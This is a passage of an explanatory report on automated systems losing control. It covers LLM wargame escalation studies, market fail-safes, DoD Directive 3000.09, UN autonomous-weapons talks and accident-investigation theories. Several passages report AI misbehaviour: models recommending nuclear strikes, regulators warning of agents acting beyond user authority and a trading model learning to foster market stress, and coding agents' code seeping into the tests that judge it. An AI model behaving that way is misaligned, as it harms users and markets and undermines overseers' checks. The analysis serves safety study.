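The strongest objection to these experiments is that a model's behaviour in a game doesn't predict what a fielded system will do. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, according to Jensen and colleagues. If changing the language can change the answer that much, the results are weak evidence of any fixed tendency to escalate.

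Leo Keay, a researcher writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that abstract games offer "limited insights" into real escalation. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes his own simulations with AI models, including one of a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tended to occur when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and it usually remained limited. His exercises with human players produced similar results for when nuclear use was most likely. But he had given the models doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, so some of the similarity may come from that material.

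*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that comparisons between models and people in realistic simulations are still scarce. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a model is unusually aggressive or the game would make anyone escalate. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends using experiments with models to generate hypotheses, alongside historical research and studies of people.

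The games also don't test the speed that distinguishes a flash war from an ordinary one. All sides choose at the same time in each round, and none of these studies measures whether a person could have intervened between rounds. The games also involve reasoning about matters such as national prestige, whereas a Patriot battery classifies radar tracks.

They are more relevant to models that advise people. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still shape the options those humans are given. Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asks only once may not learn that another run could have produced a very different recommendation.

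## Limits built into machines, markets and law

Markets have fail-safes that Scharre found missing from battlefields, and regulators have added many since the 2010 crash. Armed forces also have limits, but most are instructions to people.

### Checks inside a trading firm

Knight was the first firm the SEC fined under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Before the SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, some brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. The rule requires brokers to have pre-trade controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold or that appear to be mistakes. Each broker chooses its own thresholds.

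Suppose a broker allows a trading desk $1 million per order and $50 million in total, and a faulty program starts sending orders for $900,000. Every order passes the per-order check, but the check on the total blocks the 56th, which would bring the total to $50.4 million. If that check counts only completed trades, however, it has the same flaw as the paper-buying program, and hundreds of orders may go out before the exchange reports the first trade. The SEC therefore wanted firms to count each order as it enters the market.

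A trader can't click past such a block, but somebody at the firm can raise the threshold. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that supervises American brokers, lists common failings, including unreasonable thresholds and price checks that leave out some aggressively priced orders. Some brokers let an exchange set their thresholds, although the rule requires the broker to keep "direct and exclusive" control. A broker may use an exchange's software, the National Law Review explains, if it investigates how the software works instead of relying on the supplier's word. FINRA also checks whether firms document why they changed a threshold and whether temporary increases expire.

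In August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour. Some of its automatic blocks worked, but staff lifted several without following the firm's procedure. Goldman lost $38 million and later paid a $7 million penalty under the SEC's market access rule.

Brokers must also review their controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The certification requirement gives a senior person a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't block orders.

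### The European kill function

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets the EU's standards for trading algorithms. It requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. This kill function is an emergency measure, so somebody has to decide to use it. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities markets regulator, clarified that firms need not connect all their systems to a single button. This spares them an expensive rebuild, but staff may have to press several buttons in an emergency.

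Cancelling unexecuted orders helps most when orders are waiting, as most of Citigroup's were in 2022. At Knight, exchanges filled orders almost as fast as the router sent them, so there would have been little to cancel, and staff needed to stop the router from sending more.

Another part of RTS 6, which would have suited Knight's accident better, requires a firm to limit how many times a strategy can execute repeatedly. When a strategy reaches the limit, the system must switch off automatically until a designated person restarts it. Power Peg made about 19,000 trades per customer order, so almost any sensible limit on the router would have stopped it early. However, the standards did not apply until 2018, and Knight was an American firm.

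The European Commission's RTS 6 also requires a firm to have a clear method for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update. Tests must take place away from the live market. The firm must then deploy the algorithm with limits on, for instance, the value of its orders and the number of exchanges it uses. Once a year, the firm must stress-test its systems with twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months.

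The word "substantially" weakens the standards. Knight's programmers would probably not have called moving a counter in 2005 a substantial update to Power Peg, which nobody was using. Britain kept the standards after leaving the EU, so they were in force when the Citigroup trader typed a dollar amount into the wrong box, but testing an algorithm doesn't protect a firm from a person who gives it the wrong order.

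### A price band, step by step

A broker's checks cover only its own orders. Since 2013, American exchanges have also restricted everyone's trades in a share to a band of prices. For a large company's share above $3, the band normally extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and it doubles in width for the last 25 minutes of the day. Most smaller companies' shares have a 10% band. Software recalculates the average every 30 seconds but moves the band only when the average has changed by at least 1%.

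Suppose a share has traded at $100 for a while, so its band runs from $95 to $105. A mistaken order then arrives to sell far more shares than buyers want at that price. One of the buyers below $95 has bid $60. Without the band, some of the shares might sell for $60, but the band prevents any sale below $95. Trading continues if buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 within 15 seconds. Otherwise, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then holds an auction to find a new price.

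The band works even if the crash lasts 25 milliseconds, because it blocks the bad trades without waiting for anyone to notice them. Brokers and traders can't override it. The exchange can extend a pause, and changing the percentages requires the SEC's approval.

A slow decline can avoid triggering a pause. If the price falls from $100 by $3 a minute, it reaches the lower limit of $95 after 100 seconds, when the average has fallen by only about 0.8%, too little to move the band. But if the price falls by $1 a minute and trading is steady, the average follows about $2.50 behind. Even with the delay in moving the band, the price never gets more than about $3.50 below the figure used to set it. The share could therefore lose 20% in 20 minutes without a pause. This is partly deliberate, because people have time to react to a fall that takes 20 minutes, and the fall may reflect real news.

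Price bands also depend on correct data. On 3 June 2024, a shared data system published faulty price bands, which triggered trading pauses in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, which were worth more than $600,000 each, briefly traded at $185.10. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled those trades.

A separate circuit breaker covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. The first two pauses don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

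### 24 August 2015

The bands had their hardest test on the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 American shares and funds. More than four-fifths were in exchange-traded funds and similar products, which hold a basket of assets and trade like a single share. One large fund tracking the S&P 500 briefly fell about 26%, while the index was down little more than 5%.

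A fund like this normally trades close to the value of the shares it holds, because when its price falls below that value, arbitrageurs buy the fund and sell those shares. That morning many of the shares had not opened or were paused, so arbitrageurs could not value the fund reliably or hedge a purchase. Each pause protected traders in one share, but together the pauses disrupted the arbitrage that kept the funds' prices in line with their holdings. Menkveld and Yueshen suspected that a link between markets had broken in a similar way in the 2010 crash.

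The pauses also led to more pauses. When a fund reopened after an auction with few buyers, the low auction price became the centre of its new price band. As buyers returned, the recovering price hit the upper limit and trading paused again. Exchanges have since changed the procedure so that other venues wait for the main exchange to reopen a share, and the auction runs longer if buy and sell orders are still badly out of balance.

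A limit designed for one share can work badly for a fund whose value depends on hundreds of shares. Investors would not necessarily have done better without bands, because many would have sold at even lower prices in the first minutes.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell by 5% on the first day, and its loss reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the market closed before 10 a.m., after less than half an hour, including the pause. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

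The Chinese regulator said the breaker had a "magnet effect", meaning traders rushed to sell before it halted trading. Rushing to sell can be rational. Suppose an investor needs cash today and the index is down 6%. If she thinks there is an even chance that the market will close at 7% down and reopen another 4% lower tomorrow, waiting costs her an expected 2% or so, plus the risk of a missed payment. Her sale brings the closure nearer, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

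*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, reaches a similar result in a mathematical model of a market. The prospect of a closure lowers prices and makes them more volatile near the threshold, so the breaker makes a closure more likely.

China's experience fits the model, but investors had other reasons to sell that week. Manufacturing data were weak, the currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index lost about 21% over January, although the breaker was not in force for most of the month. The breaker may have made investors sell sooner, but it was not why they wanted to sell.

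China's two thresholds were also unusually close, at two percentage points apart. American trading stopped on four days in March 2020 after the index fell 7%, but the index did not reach the second American threshold of 13% on any of them. It closed down 9.5% on 12 March and 12% on 16 March, so a second threshold two points above the first would have stopped trading again on both days.

### Whether pauses calm a market

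Comparing prices before and after a trading pause reveals little about the pause's effect, because pauses happen when a market is unusually turbulent, and turbulence tends to subside anyway. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath instead compared pauses on the Nasdaq exchange with similar price movements that did not trigger one. They found that pauses interrupted price trends and helped the market find a new price, but did not calm it. Volatility rose afterwards, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

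A 2020 ESMA staff study of trading pauses on European exchanges found a wider gap between buying and selling prices, but lower volatility. The industry group that reviewed the American pauses of March 2020 concluded that the circuit breaker had worked as intended. It found no significant magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as they near the level that triggers a pause. However, the group's members included the exchanges that run the breaker, and its evidence was a small sample of four pauses in ten days.

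The case for blocking absurd prices is stronger than the case for pausing trading to calm people. A block prevents a bad trade whatever traders are thinking. A pause helps if buyers return, as they did after the five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash, but it may not help if they become more worried while they wait.

### Regulators on agents that trade

All these rules predate language-model agents that trade, but many still apply. If a customer's agent sends an order through an American broker, the order has to pass the broker's checks. But SEC staff describe the purpose of those checks as limiting the broker's own financial exposure. An order that puts a customer's entire $5,000 into one bad share doesn't threaten the broker, so it would probably pass.

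In its oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that their many-step reasoning can be hard to audit. It suggested that brokers consider tracking agents' actions, limiting what they can do and deciding where a person should be in the loop, but it created no new rule. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a rule it had proposed in 2023 on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive software.

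In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might trade alike and amplify a shock across the market. It also described how a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely without being told to, behaviour that ordinary testing might miss.

RTS 6 addresses that second danger better, because it requires tests of how an algorithm behaves in stressed conditions. But it relies on a firm knowing when the algorithm has changed. If a trading firm rents a language model and the supplier replaces it with a newer version, the trades may change even though the instructions have not. A cautious firm would treat the replacement as a substantial update and test again.

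### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets US Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons and requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that in 2016 American diplomats called it deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

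The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how to approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy in 2023, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". However, a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop".

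Its more concrete requirement is that a weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack vehicles in a 5 km square within 30 minutes. If the drone has found none by then and has no working radio link, it can't get that input, so its software has to end the attack.

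The directive gives no numbers, so engineers and commanders have to choose the time limit and geographic boundary programmed into the weapon. The boundary works only if the drone estimates its own position correctly, and an enemy can falsify that estimate by jamming. The boundary also does not prevent mistakes inside the permitted area. It would not have protected people near the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia if the operators had included the station in that area.

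Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. After a software change, the military must test again to check that safety features still work and to look for any new operating states the change has created. Displays must make clear which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take by itself. Such a display might have prevented the mode error that led a Patriot battery to fire at an American jet in 2003.

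The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must also approve it before the military fields it. Several categories are exempt from this review, including weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or very large attack, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. Patriot and Aegis broadly fit that description. The exemption has a good rationale, because these systems need to react quickly and have long records, but those records include most of the shootdowns described earlier. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing and human-judgement requirements.

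The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders can't easily tell how often the Pentagon reviews weapons or waives the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to say which weapons they had reviewed. Congress has since passed a provision that AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records under the title "Notification of waivers".

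### Pressure to approve weapons faster

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. He signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), so the update was due by 3 September. No new version appears to be public.

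The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and for the removal of unnecessary barriers to deploying it. It also requires government contracts to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends. A commander has good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a system during a battle. But if a supplier sees its military system going wrong, only the government can stop it.

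Similarly, the April revision of American targeting doctrine says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. The revision calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI but doesn't provide them.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons on 28 September. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should take no more than ten days once officials have the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Slow paperwork does endanger soldiers under drone attack, and repeating an identical review probably adds little. But someone has to recognise a dangerous change as material before it is reviewed, which is the same difficulty RTS 6 has with substantial updates.

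Written principles don't always reach the people who build weapons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a non-binding memo. Still, the office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

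### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. The law of war applies to all weapons, including autonomous ones, but the convention has no specific rules for them.

In September 2026, states agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (Outlook India, 2026). *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) describes the result as a consensus among government experts on elements of a possible set of rules. The experts left open whether those rules would be legally binding.

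The review conference of 16–20 November was supposed to decide the next steps. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal treaty negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding commitment. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Russia's procedural objections also led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

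Negotiators reached a compromise early on 21 November that gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto.

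Under the agreement, the experts must now produce a text by a deadline, which goes further than another round of discussion but does not yet limit any weapon. Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify, since a drone whose operator chooses the target can look identical to one that selects its own.

### What each limit relies on

| Limit | What enforces it | Who can change or lift it |
|---|---|---|
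| Broker's pre-trade threshold | Software, before an order reaches the exchange | The broker |
| European kill function | A member of staff, using the firm's software | The trading firm |
| American price band | Software at exchanges and off-exchange venues | The exchanges, with the SEC's approval |
| Time and area limits in Directive 3000.09 | The weapon's software, if engineers have built it correctly | Commanders and designers |
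| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Six approvals by senior officials, three at each stage | The deputy defence secretary, by waiver |
| International rules for autonomous weapons | Nothing yet, beyond the existing law of war | States, by consensus |

Automatic limits can be stronger in markets than in weapons because a trader needs another party to complete a trade, either an exchange or a firm that fills orders off-exchange. That party's software can refuse an order that breaks the limits. Launching a missile requires no outside party, so the limits have to be inside the weapon or its launcher. The force that wants to fire the missile also controls those settings, and an opponent can't inspect them.

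In supply chains, purchasing programs are generally not subject to a rule like Rule 15c3-5, so their owners choose whether to cap orders. The supplier sees each order before sending the goods and can hold a suspicious one. But it has less reason to do so than an exchange, because it makes money on the extra goods unless the customer returns them.

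## How accident investigators explain a loss of control

A Knight Capital technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and the firm lost more than $460 million. An investigator could stop there and recommend that technicians take more care. She could instead ask why nobody checked the work, or why managers believed the firm's controls were good enough. Each question leads to a different recommendation, and researchers have developed competing theories about which ones to ask.

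### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after a reactor partly melted down at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the accident. Two workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that cooled the plant's steam generators. The reactor shut itself down, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left the valves on their pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators judged the water level from a tank that stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water. They switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

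Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. Its parts had complex interactions, meaning they affected each other in sequences that nobody had planned and that operators could not quickly understand. The plant was also tightly coupled, so operators had little time to work out what was happening. He argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident, however good its staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

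An investigator who follows Perrow looks for small faults that combined unexpectedly, and for how much time people had to understand them. Knight's programmers moved a counter in 2005 and reused a flag in 2012, and neither change alone would have caused the accident. In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) draw on 189 interviews with people in the industry and argue that automated markets as a whole have both of Perrow's properties. Perrow did not consider every disaster in a complicated industry a normal accident, though. He blamed the 2008 financial crisis on wrongdoing by financiers instead.

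If Perrow is right, complex and tightly coupled industries should have more accidents than others. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that these industries often don't. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put manufacturing at the safe end, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. He also admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. A fairer test would have engineers rate individual designs without knowing their safety records.

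Even that test could not refute the claim that an accident will happen eventually, since a long safe record may be luck. Knight is a poor example of an unavoidable accident because a simple check on the router's output would have stopped the trading.

### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers took a more optimistic view. They studied organisations that had done dangerous work for years with few accidents, including American air traffic control and the crews of two aircraft carriers. These organisations looked for small failures before they grew, trained continuously and had backups for people and equipment. In a crisis, they let the person who knew most about the problem decide, whatever their rank. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

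An investigator using this research would examine training, earlier near misses and whether junior staff could object. She would ask why nobody on USS Gettysburg challenged the captain's decision to fire, and why a $7.5 million loss at Knight in 2011 led only to narrow repairs.

The theory would be in doubt if organisations with all these practices had as many accidents as similar ones without them. The original studies could not test this, because the researchers chose organisations for their good records. Leveson and colleagues add that those organisations had unusual advantages. The carriers were operating in peacetime and could cancel flights in bad weather, and air traffic control had barely changed its technology in 30 years. Knight, by contrast, was a competitive business changing its software to meet an exchange's opening date. A sailor can have the power to abort a carrier landing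 because aborting is nearly always safe, but at a crowded airport a pilot who aborts may fly into another aircraft's path.

In war, safety also competes with other goals. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives the example of a commander who values radio silence more than being able to monitor an autonomous weapon and shut it down. In markets, Min and Borch warn that one firm's careful practices can make everyone else less safe. The 2010 flash crash shows how this might happen. Firms that paused trading to check their data protected themselves but left the market with fewer buyers.

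The two theories also disagree about backups. Leveson and colleagues suggest that each is right about a different kind of fault, because backups protect against random failures but not against design errors. Suppose a technician misses a server in one installation out of 20, and a second technician who checks the work overlooks one such mistake in 20. If their errors are independent, both miss the server in only one installation out of 400. But if both work from a list that leaves out a server, the second technician will miss it too.

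### Leveson's method

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that both theories wrongly assume accidents begin when something fails. Her group's example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, so the lander crashed. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

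Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a program, a person, a department or a regulator, has to keep a system within a limit, such as "the router must not trade more shares than customers ordered". It needs an action it can take, feedback about the results, and an accurate model of the system's state (for a program, this is the data it has stored). An accident can happen because the controller gives no command, gives a harmful one or gives the right one too late, or because the person or system receiving the command doesn't carry it out.

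The investigator identifies the limit that failed and draws the control structure around it, from the machine up to senior management. At each level she asks what people knew and why their decisions seemed sensible to them. She then looks for poor communication between levels and for changes that made the system riskier over time.

Here is a short version for Knight, using the facts in the SEC's order. The beliefs in the third and fourth rows are inferences from what people did.

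| Controller | Action available | Feedback received | Belief held | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router software on the eighth server | Send or stop sending orders | Completed trades, which Power Peg no longer counted | Customers' orders were still unfilled | Nothing compared orders going out with orders coming in |
| Technicians installing the update | Copy the code to all eight servers | None, because nobody reviewed the work | All eight servers had the new code | No written procedure for this router, although other groups at Knight had them |
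| Technicians on 1 August | Remove code or disconnect the router | Continuing trades, and e-mails naming Power Peg that nobody used | The new code was at fault | No guidance on when to disconnect |
| Senior staff watching positions | Order a shutdown | A slow screen that did not show limits | Something was wrong, but its source was unclear | The $2 million limit could not block orders |
| Compliance staff and chief executive | Require new controls | An incomplete list of existing controls | Knight complied with the market access rule | Nobody asked which controls were missing |

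The explanation that a technician missed a server covers only the second row. A more careful technician would have prevented the accident that day, but the router would still have had no check on its output. The last row helps to explain why that check was missing, because the people who could have required it had information only about existing checks.

Knight's information about its controls was also poor. The desk that lost $7.5 million in 2011 did not appear in the firm's written description of its controls until July 2012. Employees disagreed about whether they had been instructed to evaluate the controls or merely confirm that they existed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. The chief executive did not notice the drafting error.

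The SEC found all these facts without Leveson's method, so the table is useful mainly because it sets each person's decision beside what that person knew. It also shows that a row is missing for the SEC, which was investigating Knight and did not examine its own supervision of the firm. A full analysis would cover whether SEC staff had read Knight's incomplete description before the accident, and what they had concluded from it.

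Leveson's theory is hard to test because an analyst can describe almost any accident as a failure of control. The method is easier to test. Researchers could have several teams analyse the same system before any accident, with only some of them using the method. If those teams found no more of the hazards that later caused problems than the other teams did, or if fixing what they found did not reduce accidents, the extra work would be hard to justify.

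### The Tornado, level by level

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applies the method to the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. Leveson supervised this MIT thesis, so it demonstrates the method more than it independently tests it.

Britain's Royal Air Force had already investigated and found no fault with the battery's crew. It concluded that the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. McCarthy traced the problem through seven levels, up to the coalition headquarters in Qatar. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF, probably because its data link was missing. A British missile unit normally checked the IFF of departing aircraft, but it logged no fault, and there is no evidence that the jet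 answered any query during its mission. The officers who set the approach route to the airfield did not consider where the Patriot batteries were.

McCarthy also noticed a weakness in the ground checks. If the crew that loads the codes uses the same codes to test the equipment, the test confirms that the equipment works but can't detect wrong codes. McCarthy therefore recommended an independent check, with further IFF queries during the flight.

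McCarthy relied on published reports, which often did not explain why something had happened. They left unclear why the missile unit reported nothing and why liaison staff failed to coordinate the air and land commands. The method showed which questions to ask, but only the people involved could have answered them.

### Accidents that begin with a contract

McCarthy's diagram leaves out software developers, but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (Texas National Security Review, 2024) that many military accidents begin with them. The Pentagon has traditionally bought software through a "waterfall" process, in which officials settle the requirements first and contractors then design, build and test the system. Its users often try it only near the end, when changing the design is expensive.

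Ding's cases include the collision of USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer that turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let several stations on the ship take over the steering. The crew then became confused about which station controlled each propeller. The touch screens gave them less physical feedback than mechanical throttles would have.

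The crew was tired and poorly trained on the system, but Ding traced the problems back to the system's development, which began with a 2008 contract. The developers did not consult the Navy's specialists in how people use machines. The captain routinely used the backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards, partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions. This case fits poorly with high-reliability research, which tends to favour experienced people working around bad procedures. After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

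Ding also looked at flight-planning software that the US Air Force developed with frequent user feedback. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, its developers fixed an overload within 12 hours. The quick fix is encouraging, but it was one mission, and an error in flight planning would have had different consequences from an error in a weapon.

Finding a waterfall process behind several accidents is weak evidence that it caused them, because most military software was developed that way. If 90% of systems were, there would be a 73% chance that three accidents picked at random all involved a waterfall process (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Ding's stronger evidence is specific warnings that did not lead to changes. For example, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s recalled fighting for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Aegis still lacked one when the crew of USS Vincennes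 misjudged an airliner's altitude in 1988.

### Looking for hazards in AI coding agents

Carlucci and colleagues applied three related methods to AI coding agents inside a typical AI company, without waiting for an accident. Two of the methods, including one developed by Leveson, revealed the late stop commands and the controls with no named owner described earlier. The third examines how everyday work can weaken safeguards even when nothing fails.

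This last method showed that several safeguards could weaken together. A company under pressure to work faster might grant more exceptions to its access rules, remove alarms that rarely detect anything, and give the same number of reviewers more code to check. Code written by an agent could also gradually become part of the tests used to judge its later code. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation first may check only whether the code matches it.

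These findings describe what could happen. Carlucci and colleagues declined to estimate how likely it is because the necessary data are not public. They worked from public documents, although the method for studying everyday work is meant for observing people on the job. A company could test the idea of gradual weakening by counting its access exceptions and measuring the amount of code per reviewer over a year or two.

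### Hindsight, diagrams and missing records

Once investigators know how an accident ended, the warnings that preceded it look obvious. The 97 e-mails at Knight stand out now because investigators know what "Power Peg" meant. The best protection against this hindsight is evidence gathered before the accident. US government auditors interviewed people about Aegis between September 1987 and March 1988 and found serious limits in how the Navy had tested it. The Vincennes did not shoot down the airliner until July 1988, so the accident could not have influenced their answers.

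Analysts can also draw different diagrams from the same facts. McCarthy traced the Tornado's loss up the chain of command and recommended better training and procedures, while Ding traced it to a 1985 software contract and recommended changing how the Pentagon buys software. Anyone left off the diagram is unlikely to receive a recommendation. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably have drawn different control structures, but argue that the methods at least make an analyst's judgements visible, so that others can challenge them.

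Military secrecy makes this worse. Ding studied only American cases, partly because interviews and records from elsewhere were hard to get. He adds that the officers on boards of inquiry tend to avoid examining how a system was bought, since that could implicate senior officials. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times and never names RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

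Public databases of AI incidents seem to offer a way round the problem of single cases, but many rely on news reports and can't give accident rates. The number of incidents they record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × accidents per use × share reported

A rise in reported accidents does not necessarily mean a higher accident rate. Suppose a database lists 10 accidents with software agents one year and 50 the next. The accident rate halved if people used agents ten times as much and journalists reported the same share of accidents, but it did not change if use stayed the same and journalists reported five times the share. Reports can also arrive late. The Therac-25, a radiation machine with faulty software, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the public learned of them nearly two years after the first.

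Even with good records, the accident rate depends on what the analyst divides by. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents, including the American jet's attack on a Patriot battery, in 12 Patriot engagements in 2003, a rate of 25%. Dividing only the two shootdowns by the 41,000 coalition flights that McCarthy cites gives about one per 20,000 flights. The 25% figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a Patriot battery's decision to fire, and the rate per flight is more useful to a pilot.

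### Blaming the nearest operator

Elish, a researcher who studies technology and society, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for an accident they could only partly control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Two weeks after Three Mile Island, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error, although the control room had given the operators misleading information. Elish found that news reports also concentrated on the pilots after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. One of the pilots then raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The pilots' controls did not move together,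 so at one point one pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew it. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. Reporters attributed the Therac-25 overdoses to a computer error, partly, Elish argues, because investigators had already identified the manufacturer's fault when the story became public. Regulators fined the firms in the Knight and Citigroup cases. Her theory that operators take the blame therefore fits the first weeks after a dramatic accident best. She supports it with a few well-known cases, but a count of who was blamed across many accidents would be more convincing.

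Individual accountability still matters, because an operator who knows that investigators will always blame the system has less reason to be careful. The driver of the Uber test car in Tempe was streaming a television show when she should have been watching the road. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since society can't hold a machine accountable in the same way. Leveson's method excludes blame, which is sensible when the aim is to learn why people acted as they did. A court or an employer may still have to decide whether somebody was negligent.

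Elish objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designers'. Designers and managers can also be held individually accountable. Uber's managers, for example, had left operators to work alone and rarely checked on them. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers for failing to manage the navigation system properly. According to Ding, nobody responsible for developing that system was held accountable.
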